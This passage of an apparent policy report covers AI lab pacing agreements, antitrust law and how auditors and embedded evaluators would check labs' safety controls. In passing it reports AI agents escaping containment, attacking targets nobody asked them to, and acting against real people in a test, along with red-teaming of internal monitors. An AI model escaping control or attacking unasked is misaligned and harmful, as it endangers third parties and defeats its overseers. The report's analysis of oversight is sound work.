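If the companies win on the research exemption, European law will have much the same gap as Trump's June order and will not cover a model that escapes months before its release. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would cover more of the period before release.

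## Agreeing to slow down: competition between companies and antitrust law

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all backed a call to slow AI development, and their companies kept building more capable models. A company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still have good reasons not to go first, though some of this behavior may be hypocrisy. The companies could try to slow down together, but American antitrust law forbids many such agreements.

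### A game with two labs

Suppose two labs each choose whether to pace or race over the next six months. The payoffs below measure how well each lab does by its own standards, counting money, influence and safety together.

| | Lab B paces | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A paces | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| Lab A races | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If Lab B slows down, Lab A gets a payoff of 3 by slowing down too and 4 by racing. If Lab B races, Lab A gets 1 by slowing down and 2 by racing. Lab A therefore does better by racing whatever Lab B does, and the same is true for Lab B. Both labs race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed down. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied to the labs.

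A penalty can change the outcome. If a lab is fined F whenever it races, racing is worth 4 − F against a rival that paces and 2 − F against one that races, while pacing is still worth 3 and 1. Once F is above 1, pacing is better in both cases. The fine has to be larger if racing might go undetected. If the enforcer catches racing only one time in four, F must be above 4.

The labs might also manage without a fine, because they will face the same choice again. Suppose the rounds never end, and that once either lab races, both race ever after. Let d be the value today of a payoff that arrives one round later, as a share of the same payoff now. A lab that cheats gains 1 in the current round, because it gets 4 instead of 3. In every later round it loses 1, because it gets 2 instead of 3. Those losses add up to d + d² + d³ and so on, which equals d/(1 − d). Pacing therefore holds only if:

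d/(1 − d) ≥ 1, which means d ≥ ½

So each lab has to value the next round at least half as much as the present one. This condition is probably easy to meet, since few companies would halve the value of a profit because it was six months away. Repetition makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two labs that expect each other to race will keep racing, because neither gains by stopping alone.

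The threat of later punishment also depends on there being another round, so d has to include the chance that one takes place. If a lab thinks that the first company to automate AI research will pull permanently ahead, and that this will probably happen in the coming round, its d is below ½ however patient it is. A larger payoff from racing alone also makes the agreement harder to sustain. If that payoff were 10 instead of 4, the fine would have to be above 7 and d at least ⅞.

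Slow detection also raises the minimum d. If the other lab takes two rounds to notice, the cheating lab collects its extra 1 twice before losing anything, so d has to be at least 0.71. If the other lab takes four rounds, d has to be at least 0.84.

The game misleads in some ways. There are at least five leading American labs, not two, and a lab that races to punish one cheater also hurts the labs that kept their word. Labs can also slow down by degrees, and one with a comfortable lead can slow down a little without losing it.

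More seriously, the payoffs assume that a lab always does best by racing while its rival holds back. An executive who feared that racing would end in disaster for everyone, including the company, might value racing while the rival holds back at 2 instead of 4. The lab would then do best by matching its rival, whether the rival paced or raced. Two such labs would not need a fine to keep pacing, only good evidence of what the other was doing. Anthropic took roughly this position in June, when it wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). The statement is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do, because it is easy to make while nobody can verify a slowdown.

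### From the employees' letter to the September essay

An appeal to the labs' conscience failed in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked them all to pause large training runs for six months. Felstead notes that tens of thousands of people signed its open letter, but no lab paused because none could be confident that the others would follow.

In 2026, the calls to slow down came from inside the labs. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to ask explicitly for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause, according to Axios. It argued that one lab pausing alone would do little except change which company was ahead. A useful pause would need several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check on one another. They would also have to agree in advance on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

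The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" followed on 28 July and gathered more than 1,200 signatures. Nolan lists Amodei among the signers, along with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. The signers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they wanted the option to slow down later and did not want a pause.

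Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording, and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. That makes the letter look partly like a company position, and a lab gave up nothing by signing it. It still mattered that senior scientists at four rivals described the problem in the same way. In the version of the game where labs mainly need reassurance, it helps to know that a rival's chief scientist is worried too.

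Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building AI. Second, in the Hugging Face break-in, a group of agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over a large share of the computers on the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

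The essay sets out three steps:

1. Each lab gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once and alone.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei wrote that some of this coordination was "legally challenging" and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, above all China.

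Only the second step is an agreement to slow down. The first step makes such an agreement easier to keep, because an evaluator inside a lab can tell the other labs whether that lab is slowing down.

Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of the time. They can learn far more from current models, and he thinks an extra year or two of work on them would greatly reduce the risk. He knows the research well, but nobody has measured how much difference the extra time would make.

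Altman, Musk and Hassabis all responded favourably on the day the essay appeared. Altman promised that OpenAI would also have embedded evaluators. Lexie White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Hassabis said "the direction is correct" but thought parts of the plan needed more work. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported independent evaluators but also wanted to spread AI's benefits faster, and warned against letting "a handful of entities" control the process. Within days, OpenAI had copied the least demanding of Anthropic's steps. On the more demanding step of slowing development, the executives had supported the idea without saying how much they would slow down.

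### How far one lab can slow down

In late November Amodei announced that Anthropic had unilaterally slowed down a little, delaying pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, of its next model by at least six weeks. The main reasons were to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. After training any model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable.

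Six weeks is about a fifth of the seven-month lead that Epoch AI estimated for Mythos Preview, so the delay could hurt Anthropic competitively. The 14-day limit is much more modest and falls well short of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require. Outsiders do not know when Anthropic had planned to start training, and the company might have needed the better security anyway. OpenAI had also paused some training, but it was responding to an emergency after its agents escaped.

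These cases show that small slowdowns are more feasible than the simple game predicts. A lab can slow down by part of its lead and still be ahead, so a lab with a bigger lead can slow down more. But a lab can't slow down by the year or two that Amodei thinks would make a large difference and remain a leading lab.

Amodei also argues that a careful leader can get its rivals to adopt its practices. He says that when recruits joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he told them to say so to the companies they had turned down, and those companies then became more interested in the practice. This probably works best when adopting the practice would hurt a company much less than losing good researchers. Being ahead makes this influence stronger, but Amodei admits that it "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic, by racing to stay in front, induces other labs to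 race as well. If so, it would help most for the leader to slow down, because its rivals would have less to catch up with.

### Investors and the stock market

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that commercial incentives cause a race to the bottom but points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning it. While Amodei was writing about slowing down, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf doubts that an industry in this position should police itself.

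The shares began trading on 19 November. Investors who paid for rapid growth can sell if they don't get it, which lowers the share price, makes it more expensive for the company to raise money and leaves employees who hold shares poorer. Axios reported that roughly 40% of the American stock market was tied to AI, so other people's savings are also at risk. A slowdown that lowered those share prices would be unpopular with many voters who have never used a frontier model.

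Still, Amodei announced the training delay only 11 days after the listing. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public purpose against profit. This protects directors who choose caution, but it doesn't make them choose it, and it won't stop shareholders from selling.

Investors might like a slowdown that covered every lab. The labs spend enormous sums on chips and data centres largely because their rivals do, and if they all slowed down together, each could spend less without falling behind. In the game, this is the move from 2 each to 3 each. Investors would gain even if the slowdown made nobody safer, so officials have reason to be suspicious when companies ask to slow down together.

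### The case against slowing down

Some opponents think the danger is exaggerated. Trump rejected the September calls, described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy", and wondered why executives would want regulation that could bankrupt them. Anthropic concedes that progress that looks exponential may level off, in which case development would slow down without any agreement.

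A more serious objection is that people would die because of the delay. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right and pacing delayed the cures by a year, millions of people could die who would otherwise have lived. Whether the delay is worth it depends on how much it reduces the risk from AI. Suppose, for illustration, that a year's delay led to 5 million deaths and that an AI disaster would kill a billion people. The delay would be worth it if it cut the chance of the disaster by more than half a percentage point. Amodei clearly thinks it would, though people who think the danger is tiny clearly disagree.

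Delay would probably do less harm than this suggests. Doctors and biologists could keep using existing models while AI labs held back the next ones, and clinical trials take years no matter how capable the model that designed the drug is. The labs could also agree to stop only when a test shows that a model has a dangerous ability. Such an agreement would cause very little delay if the danger never appeared, which makes it easier to defend than a fixed limit on speed.

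A partial slowdown could also make matters worse by letting the least careful labs catch up, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its commitment to pause. This is a strong argument against a pact between two or three companies, but a weak one if all the leading labs join.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

The table of payoffs would describe a price-fixing cartel equally well. Two firms that agree to keep prices high get 3 each, either can get 4 by secretly undercutting the other, and if they compete they get 2 each. Customers are better off when the firms compete, and antitrust law exists to keep them competing. The table can't distinguish a safety pact from a cartel because it leaves out everyone except the two companies.

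Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering any justification. Agreements to fix prices or limit output usually fall into this group. Felstead argues that a joint pause is in form an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be promising one another not to develop or sell products.

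Governments have acted before against agreements to hold back technology. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American car makers, alleging that they had agreed not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million over an agreement not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI labs that agreed to slow down would have a much better motive than the car makers were accused of having, because they would be holding back a dangerous technology instead of pollution controls, but a good motive is no defense if the agreement is illegal per se.

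A safety justification may not help much under the rule of reason either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition generally produces better results, and the engineers could not ask a court to exempt their profession.

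The labs could try to distinguish their case by arguing that the engineers banned price bidding on every project, however simple, whereas a pause after a failed safety test would stop only the failed model and others like it. They could also argue that buyers want safe models, so a common safety test improves the product and helps competition. But the catastrophes the labs worry about would mostly hurt people who never bought anything from them, and a court comparing benefits and harms within a market may have no way to count the harm to those people. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards AI because the risks are so large, but a company's lawyer could hardly promise that.

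The legal risk depends on how the labs design the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, the others stop work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the failed model meets a safety threshold. If each lab decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If the labs sign a contract with each other to stop, they risk automatic condemnation. Separate contracts between each lab and the same auditor would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still halt another company's product.

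Labs can't make a pause work without making it legally riskier. In the game-theory model, labs keep to the slower pace if they expect rivals to notice cheating and respond to it. A good agreement therefore needs clear promises, inspections and consequences for labs that break them. A plaintiff needs the same things to prove that an agreement exists.

A company that loses an antitrust case pays three times the damages. Customers can sue as a class, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government approves of the agreement. A cautious general counsel may reject the agreement just to avoid years of litigation, even if the company would probably win.

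### Lobbying together

Antitrust law lets competitors jointly ask the government for a slowdown, even if they would profit from it. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled in favour of a group of railroads that had campaigned together for laws that would hurt truckers. It reasoned that the Sherman Act regulates business, not politics, and that officials need to hear what people want. The Constitution also protects the right to petition the government. Antitrust law can still apply to sham campaigns, such as a baseless lawsuit that a company files only to hinder a rival.

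So the labs can sign a joint letter, draft a bill together and send their executives to the White House together, but they can't privately agree to slow down while they wait for an answer. The July letter was well within these limits, because the signers asked the government to act and promised nothing to one another.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI (by then called SpaceXAI) and Google on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, so subscribers get less for their money. They do not object to a company slowing down alone, asking for regulation or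 seeking an antitrust exemption.

Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* built their case almost entirely from public statements, without leaked emails or secret witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption before starting work. The next day, Chris Lehane confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs say this proves that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway.

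The plaintiffs have a difficult case. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required such plaintiffs to set out facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behaviour by rivals is not enough. It is hard to say what these companies agreed to do, because nobody named a rate of progress, a date or a model to delay. Hassabis's reply does not sound like someone accepting an offer. Altman's comment was about starting to give the public confidence in safety, which a lab can do without slowing down. The weeks of private work help the plaintiffs most, but that work could have been entirely about safety standards. The plaintiffs also have to show that subscribers got less.

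The suit can affect the labs even if it fails. If a judge lets it go ahead, the plaintiffs can demand the companies' internal messages about what they discussed. That possibility gives lawyers a reason to stop safety staff at rival labs from talking to each other. It also gives Anthropic a reason to describe its six-week delay as its own decision, since a company is free to slow down alone.

### Ways to make an agreement lawful

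Some cooperation needs no special permission. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves the labs more room for joint safety work than talk of a waiver suggests. He is surely right about sharing technical information. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyberattack information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Labs could reasonably rely on the same principle to warn one another about how an AI agent escaped.

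A company can ask the Justice Department for a review letter saying whether it intends to challenge a proposed plan. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. The answer can take months, although in 2020 the agencies promised to answer questions about joint work on the pandemic within seven days. A favourable letter would reassure the labs and set limits on what they could discuss, but it does not stop customers or states from suing, and the department can change its mind. A letter would work well for joint testing but poorly for a binding pause.

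The agencies could also publish general guidance. They withdrew their old guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and have since asked the public about new ones. Felstead reports that several responses asked for protection for safety work between labs. In new guidelines, the agencies could explain when they would judge a pause by the rule of reason instead of condemning it outright.

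The labs could write common safety tests through a standards body that also includes customers, researchers and smaller developers. A test is easier to defend under antitrust law than an agreed limit on the pace of development, because it slows only the labs whose models fail it, and only until they fix the problem. A 2004 law relaxes the antitrust rules for standards bodies that notify the government, but it doesn't protect the companies taking part.

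Companies have misused safety standards to block competitors before. In the 1980s, makers of steel conduit packed a standards meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of an electrical code, claiming that it was unsafe. The Supreme Court refused to treat this as protected lobbying because the standards body was private. An AI standard that only the richest labs could afford to meet would invite the accusation that it, too, was meant to block competitors.

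The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies that help national defence. A company that keeps to an approved agreement has a defence against federal and state antitrust suits, which is much stronger protection than a review letter. The attorney general must first consult the FTC's chair and find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work. Officials run the drafting meetings, and an agreement expires after five years unless they renew it.

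These conditions would suit a pacing agreement quite well, and Congress would not have to pass a new law. But the government has mostly used such agreements to increase the supply of goods, such as medical supplies in 2020. It would have to explain how making less of a product helps national defence, after the White House spent a year saying that America must stay ahead. Labs may also hesitate to rely on a law that the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic in February.

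**An exemption from Congress.** Congress could pass a statute that protects a pause from every kind of antitrust suit and sets conditions, such as a government observer at each meeting, publication of the agreement and a ban on discussing prices. Passing it would be politically difficult. Huamani reports that Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption.

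FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want an antitrust exemption and new regulation at the same time. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026). The combination does deserve suspicion, because regulation could keep newcomers out while an exemption let the established labs compete less. The attorney general would also have to consult Ferguson about a Defense Production Act agreement.

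Amodei had asked for narrow antitrust relief to cover certain safety conversations. By October AI companies were asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's term meant that the companies were building defences against competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

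Antitrust experts were nearly as unenthusiastic in November, when a business lobby asked a group of them whether an agreed slowdown needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One said that industries had long used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition. Another worried that Congress would write rules that the technology soon made obsolete, and noted that agencies can withdraw guidance more easily. A third thought the labs' incentives were poor enough to require regulation in advance. At least one was open to an exemption, fearing that explicit coordination without clear limits would lead to ever more coordination.

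Their preference for guidance makes sense for testing and sharing information, but guidance is less useful for an enforceable pause. One of the experts warned that the *Professional Engineers* ruling may prevent agencies and courts from excusing a loss of competition because it makes people safer. If that expert is right, a promise from officials not to sue would not make the agreement lawful.

If a law required each lab to stop when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, the labs would not need to agree with one another. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution, since a company that obeys a binding rule is not conspiring with anyone. The law would also supply the penalty that the game requires.

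It has to be a legal duty, not just encouragement from officials. In 1940 oil companies accused of propping up petrol prices argued that the government had known about their scheme and gone along with it. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. The September accord carries little antitrust risk, since monitoring a model and hiring an auditor do not limit what a lab can sell. But if the same six companies met at the White House and agreed to delay their next models, the president's approval alone would not protect them.

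## How compliance would be checked

Six companies are due to hire auditors by the end of December 2026 to assess whether their safety controls work. An auditor needs a definition of "work", evidence, permission to collect it, and someone to report to who can act if the controls fail. The 2026 agreements address some of these needs but not others.

### One promise, from standard to penalty

Some controls are meant to keep an AI agent inside the computer systems it has permission to use. A control of this kind failed before the Hugging Face break-in. A promise that such a control "works as intended" can be checked only if it includes a number or a rule, for example that an agent gets out in fewer than 1 in 100 test tasks.

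No shared standard of this sort exists. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, wants outside evaluators to spend less effort checking claims and more producing and publishing evidence, as scientists do. That seems right for loss of control as a whole, where there are no settled methods. But a company could make a narrow, precise promise about a single safeguard at any time.

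Auditors would also need a very large number of tests to show that escapes are rare. If an auditor sets 300 test tasks and no agent gets out, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true escape rate is below 1 in 100, because a 1% rate would produce 300 clean results only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). That isn't very reassuring at a lab that runs hundreds of thousands of tasks. When Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its test runs, it found break-ins at three organisations. If three runs were responsible, the rate was 1 in 47,000, and an auditor would need about 141,000 clean tests to rule out a rate that high with the same confidence.

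An auditor who only samples will probably miss the rare failures that matter most. Auditors can instead search the records of what agents did, or try to defeat the controls themselves. A METR staff member spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring, and a two-person team that included a METR employee later did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new weaknesses, and neither would have been possible from outside the company.

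The table compares the accord with the June testing order and with Anthropic's arrangement with METR.

| Step | June testing order | Accord and December dates | Anthropic's arrangement with METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Secret tests of a model's hacking ability, not of the company's controls | Each company writes its own | None agreed in advance |
| Evidence | The model itself | Blank | Internal data, tools and staff |
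| Access | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Blank | Similar to an employee's |
| Report | Agencies may share their assessment with the developer | Goes to a committee of the board | METR publishes it, with redactions |
| Who can act on it | Officials, but only under other laws | The company | The company |
| Consequence of failure | Blank | The company should fix the problem | Blank |

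The last row has the least in it. If an auditor found that agents escape ten times as often as the company's standard allows, and told the board committee, the auditor would have no further duty or power under the accord. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier's report would also go to the Commerce Department.

### Four kinds of checker

| | Access | Independence | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | The widest, and continuous | The weakest, since its managers work for the company | Whatever the company's leaders give it |
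| Paid external auditor | What the contract allows | An outside body, but the company chooses and pays it | Can report failures to the board, or resign |
| Embedded evaluator | Close to an employee's | An outside body that needs the company's continued goodwill | Can publish, subject to redactions |
| Government tester | Models the company agrees to share | No fees at stake, but its government has other aims | Can inform officials who hold legal powers |

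Testers' access matters because tests run just before release can miss an earlier escape. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, makes this point about the Hugging Face break-in in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place it runs a model. A tester who sees only the model can't assess those procedures. Apollo Research sells this kind of testing, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the summer's events support it.

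Government testers have knowledge that other testers lack. Anthropic credits the American and British government testers with deep expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and how attackers think. But neither body can compel a lab to do anything. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from Britain's AISI, says the institute is not seeking to mandate requirements and wants to develop best practice that could later inform formal standards. The European Commission's AI Office, however, can compel labs under the AI Act.

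Testers can have accidents too. In August, Britain's AISI reported that agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring, and resumed most of its work at the end of September, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

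Outside testers are also short of time and computing power. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes researchers struggling with faster releases and soaring computing costs. METR secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, which is a lot for a nonprofit but very little compared with the budgets of the labs it examines.

### What embedding has meant so far

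Anthropic began to carry out Amodei's September promise of embedded evaluators on 15 October, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The evaluators see that information and tell the public what they conclude from it.

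Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic has no veto over their conclusions, but it can require them to redact confidential details.

On 5 November METR published its first findings under high access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), about how far AI was speeding up research at the company. METR stated its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings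 depended on them, and it printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic's reason is respectable. A detailed account of how one lab accelerates its research would help every other lab, and publishing it could speed up the race. But readers now have to trust METR's judgement, which is what Cotra hoped to avoid. After METR's Hugging Face report, Cotra wrote that a careful reader's interpretation would be about as good as the evaluators' own. That isn't true of the October assessment. An earlier pilot covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI went better. The resulting report, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, says that no redaction mattered to its conclusions except where noted.

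METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too small a sample. In November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

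OpenAI followed on 16 November by signing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length. Apollo Research will place six people inside the company for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards.

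OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can't publish anything based on what staff told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research may say so. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so Goodfire looks more like a contractor than a check on OpenAI.

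Mowshowitz reasonably thinks that the four choices are good but that the programme still falls short of what Altman promised, because access is limited to particular assessments. OpenAI presents the agreements as a way of meeting its commitments under the accord, which demand less than Altman promised, and it can probably cite them when the December deadline for hiring an auditor arrives.

### When the company picks and pays

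A company that chooses its own auditor can get a lenient audit without bribing anyone. Charlie Bullock warned that auditors would compete to be the least bothersome under Anthropic's draft bill, and the same concern applies to the accord. The problem is worse in a small market. Only six companies signed the accord, so an auditor that one of them drops for being too strict loses a sixth of its possible clients, and the other five may avoid it too.

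An example from accounting is the energy company Enron, which in 2000 paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the listed companies they audit, required a committee of independent directors to hire the auditor, and created a board to inspect auditors' work. The accord copies the committee but has nothing like the inspection board.

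Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no shares in the company they assess and do not depend on it. It has chosen Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses adopt AI, as one of them. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture is big enough to survive losing one client, but it profits when businesses trust AI. Anthropic concedes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

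METR has different ties to AI companies. It lists "access and tokens" among the things that labs have provided (tokens are the units in which companies measure a model's use). It has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, and argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for accountants, who may not audit people they have lived with or dated.

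The essay goes too far when it suggests that embedding METR looks like an attempt to evade oversight, since METR keeps publishing conclusions that Anthropic would not welcome. Its argument about authority is stronger. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but unlike a bank, which cannot remove its supervisors, Anthropic could end METR's access whenever it wished.

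### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence about paid auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, India. The state requires many industrial plants to have a yearly pollution audit, and each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a different system over two years and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

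They took 473 plants and picked about half at random. The rest carried on as before. For the chosen plants, the researchers changed several things together:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Other technicians revisited a random sample of plants and took the same readings again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

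The old system was badly corrupted. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in their smoke, but 59% actually did, and a suspicious number of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants' pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the dirtiest plants improved. The drop was modest, but the researchers had changed only the auditors' incentives, not the pollution limits.

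If the remedy were applied to AI, labs would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would use the money to assign auditors and have a second team repeat some of their work. This wouldn't need a new science of AI safety. It could start with the accord's six companies, but they would have to give up choosing their own auditors. Even the FRONTIER Act wouldn't require that, since it would let developers hire verifiers from a licensed list.

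Some of the remedy would work poorly for AI labs. Technicians in Gujarat could check an auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney again, but two competent teams might honestly disagree about whether a lab's controls are adequate. Repeating the work would catch an auditor who had skipped tests or misreported results, but not one who had judged generously. Random assignment also needs a pool of qualified firms, and each new firm a lab lets in could leak its secrets. Honest reports may have changed the plants' behaviour mainly because they went to a regulator that could close a plant, and nobody with that power reads the reports of the accord's auditors. The researchers also made all their changes at once, so they couldn't say how much each one contributed.

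### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators inside a company learn a lot from talking to its staff, so it matters whether staff feel free to speak. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees and advisers, and the company answered the next day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

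OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it did not specify what the three had done.

The researchers deny mishandling anything. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and according to the letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts.

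Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss someone who leaks its secrets, and "talking to METR" could cover anything from answering a question to handing over files METR had no permission to see. But OpenAI hasn't published the rule the researchers broke, so the remaining staff can't easily tell what they may say to an evaluator. The three said former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If that is true, the dismissals made the evaluators' work harder, whatever the researchers did. METR still went on to sign the November agreement with OpenAI.

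The law does little to protect staff who talk to evaluators. California's SB 53 protects certain safety employees who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers, but it doesn't cover reports to private evaluators. A lab that wants embedding to work could publish a short list of what staff may tell evaluators without asking permission, and promise not to punish anyone who keeps to it.

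### Models that recognise tests

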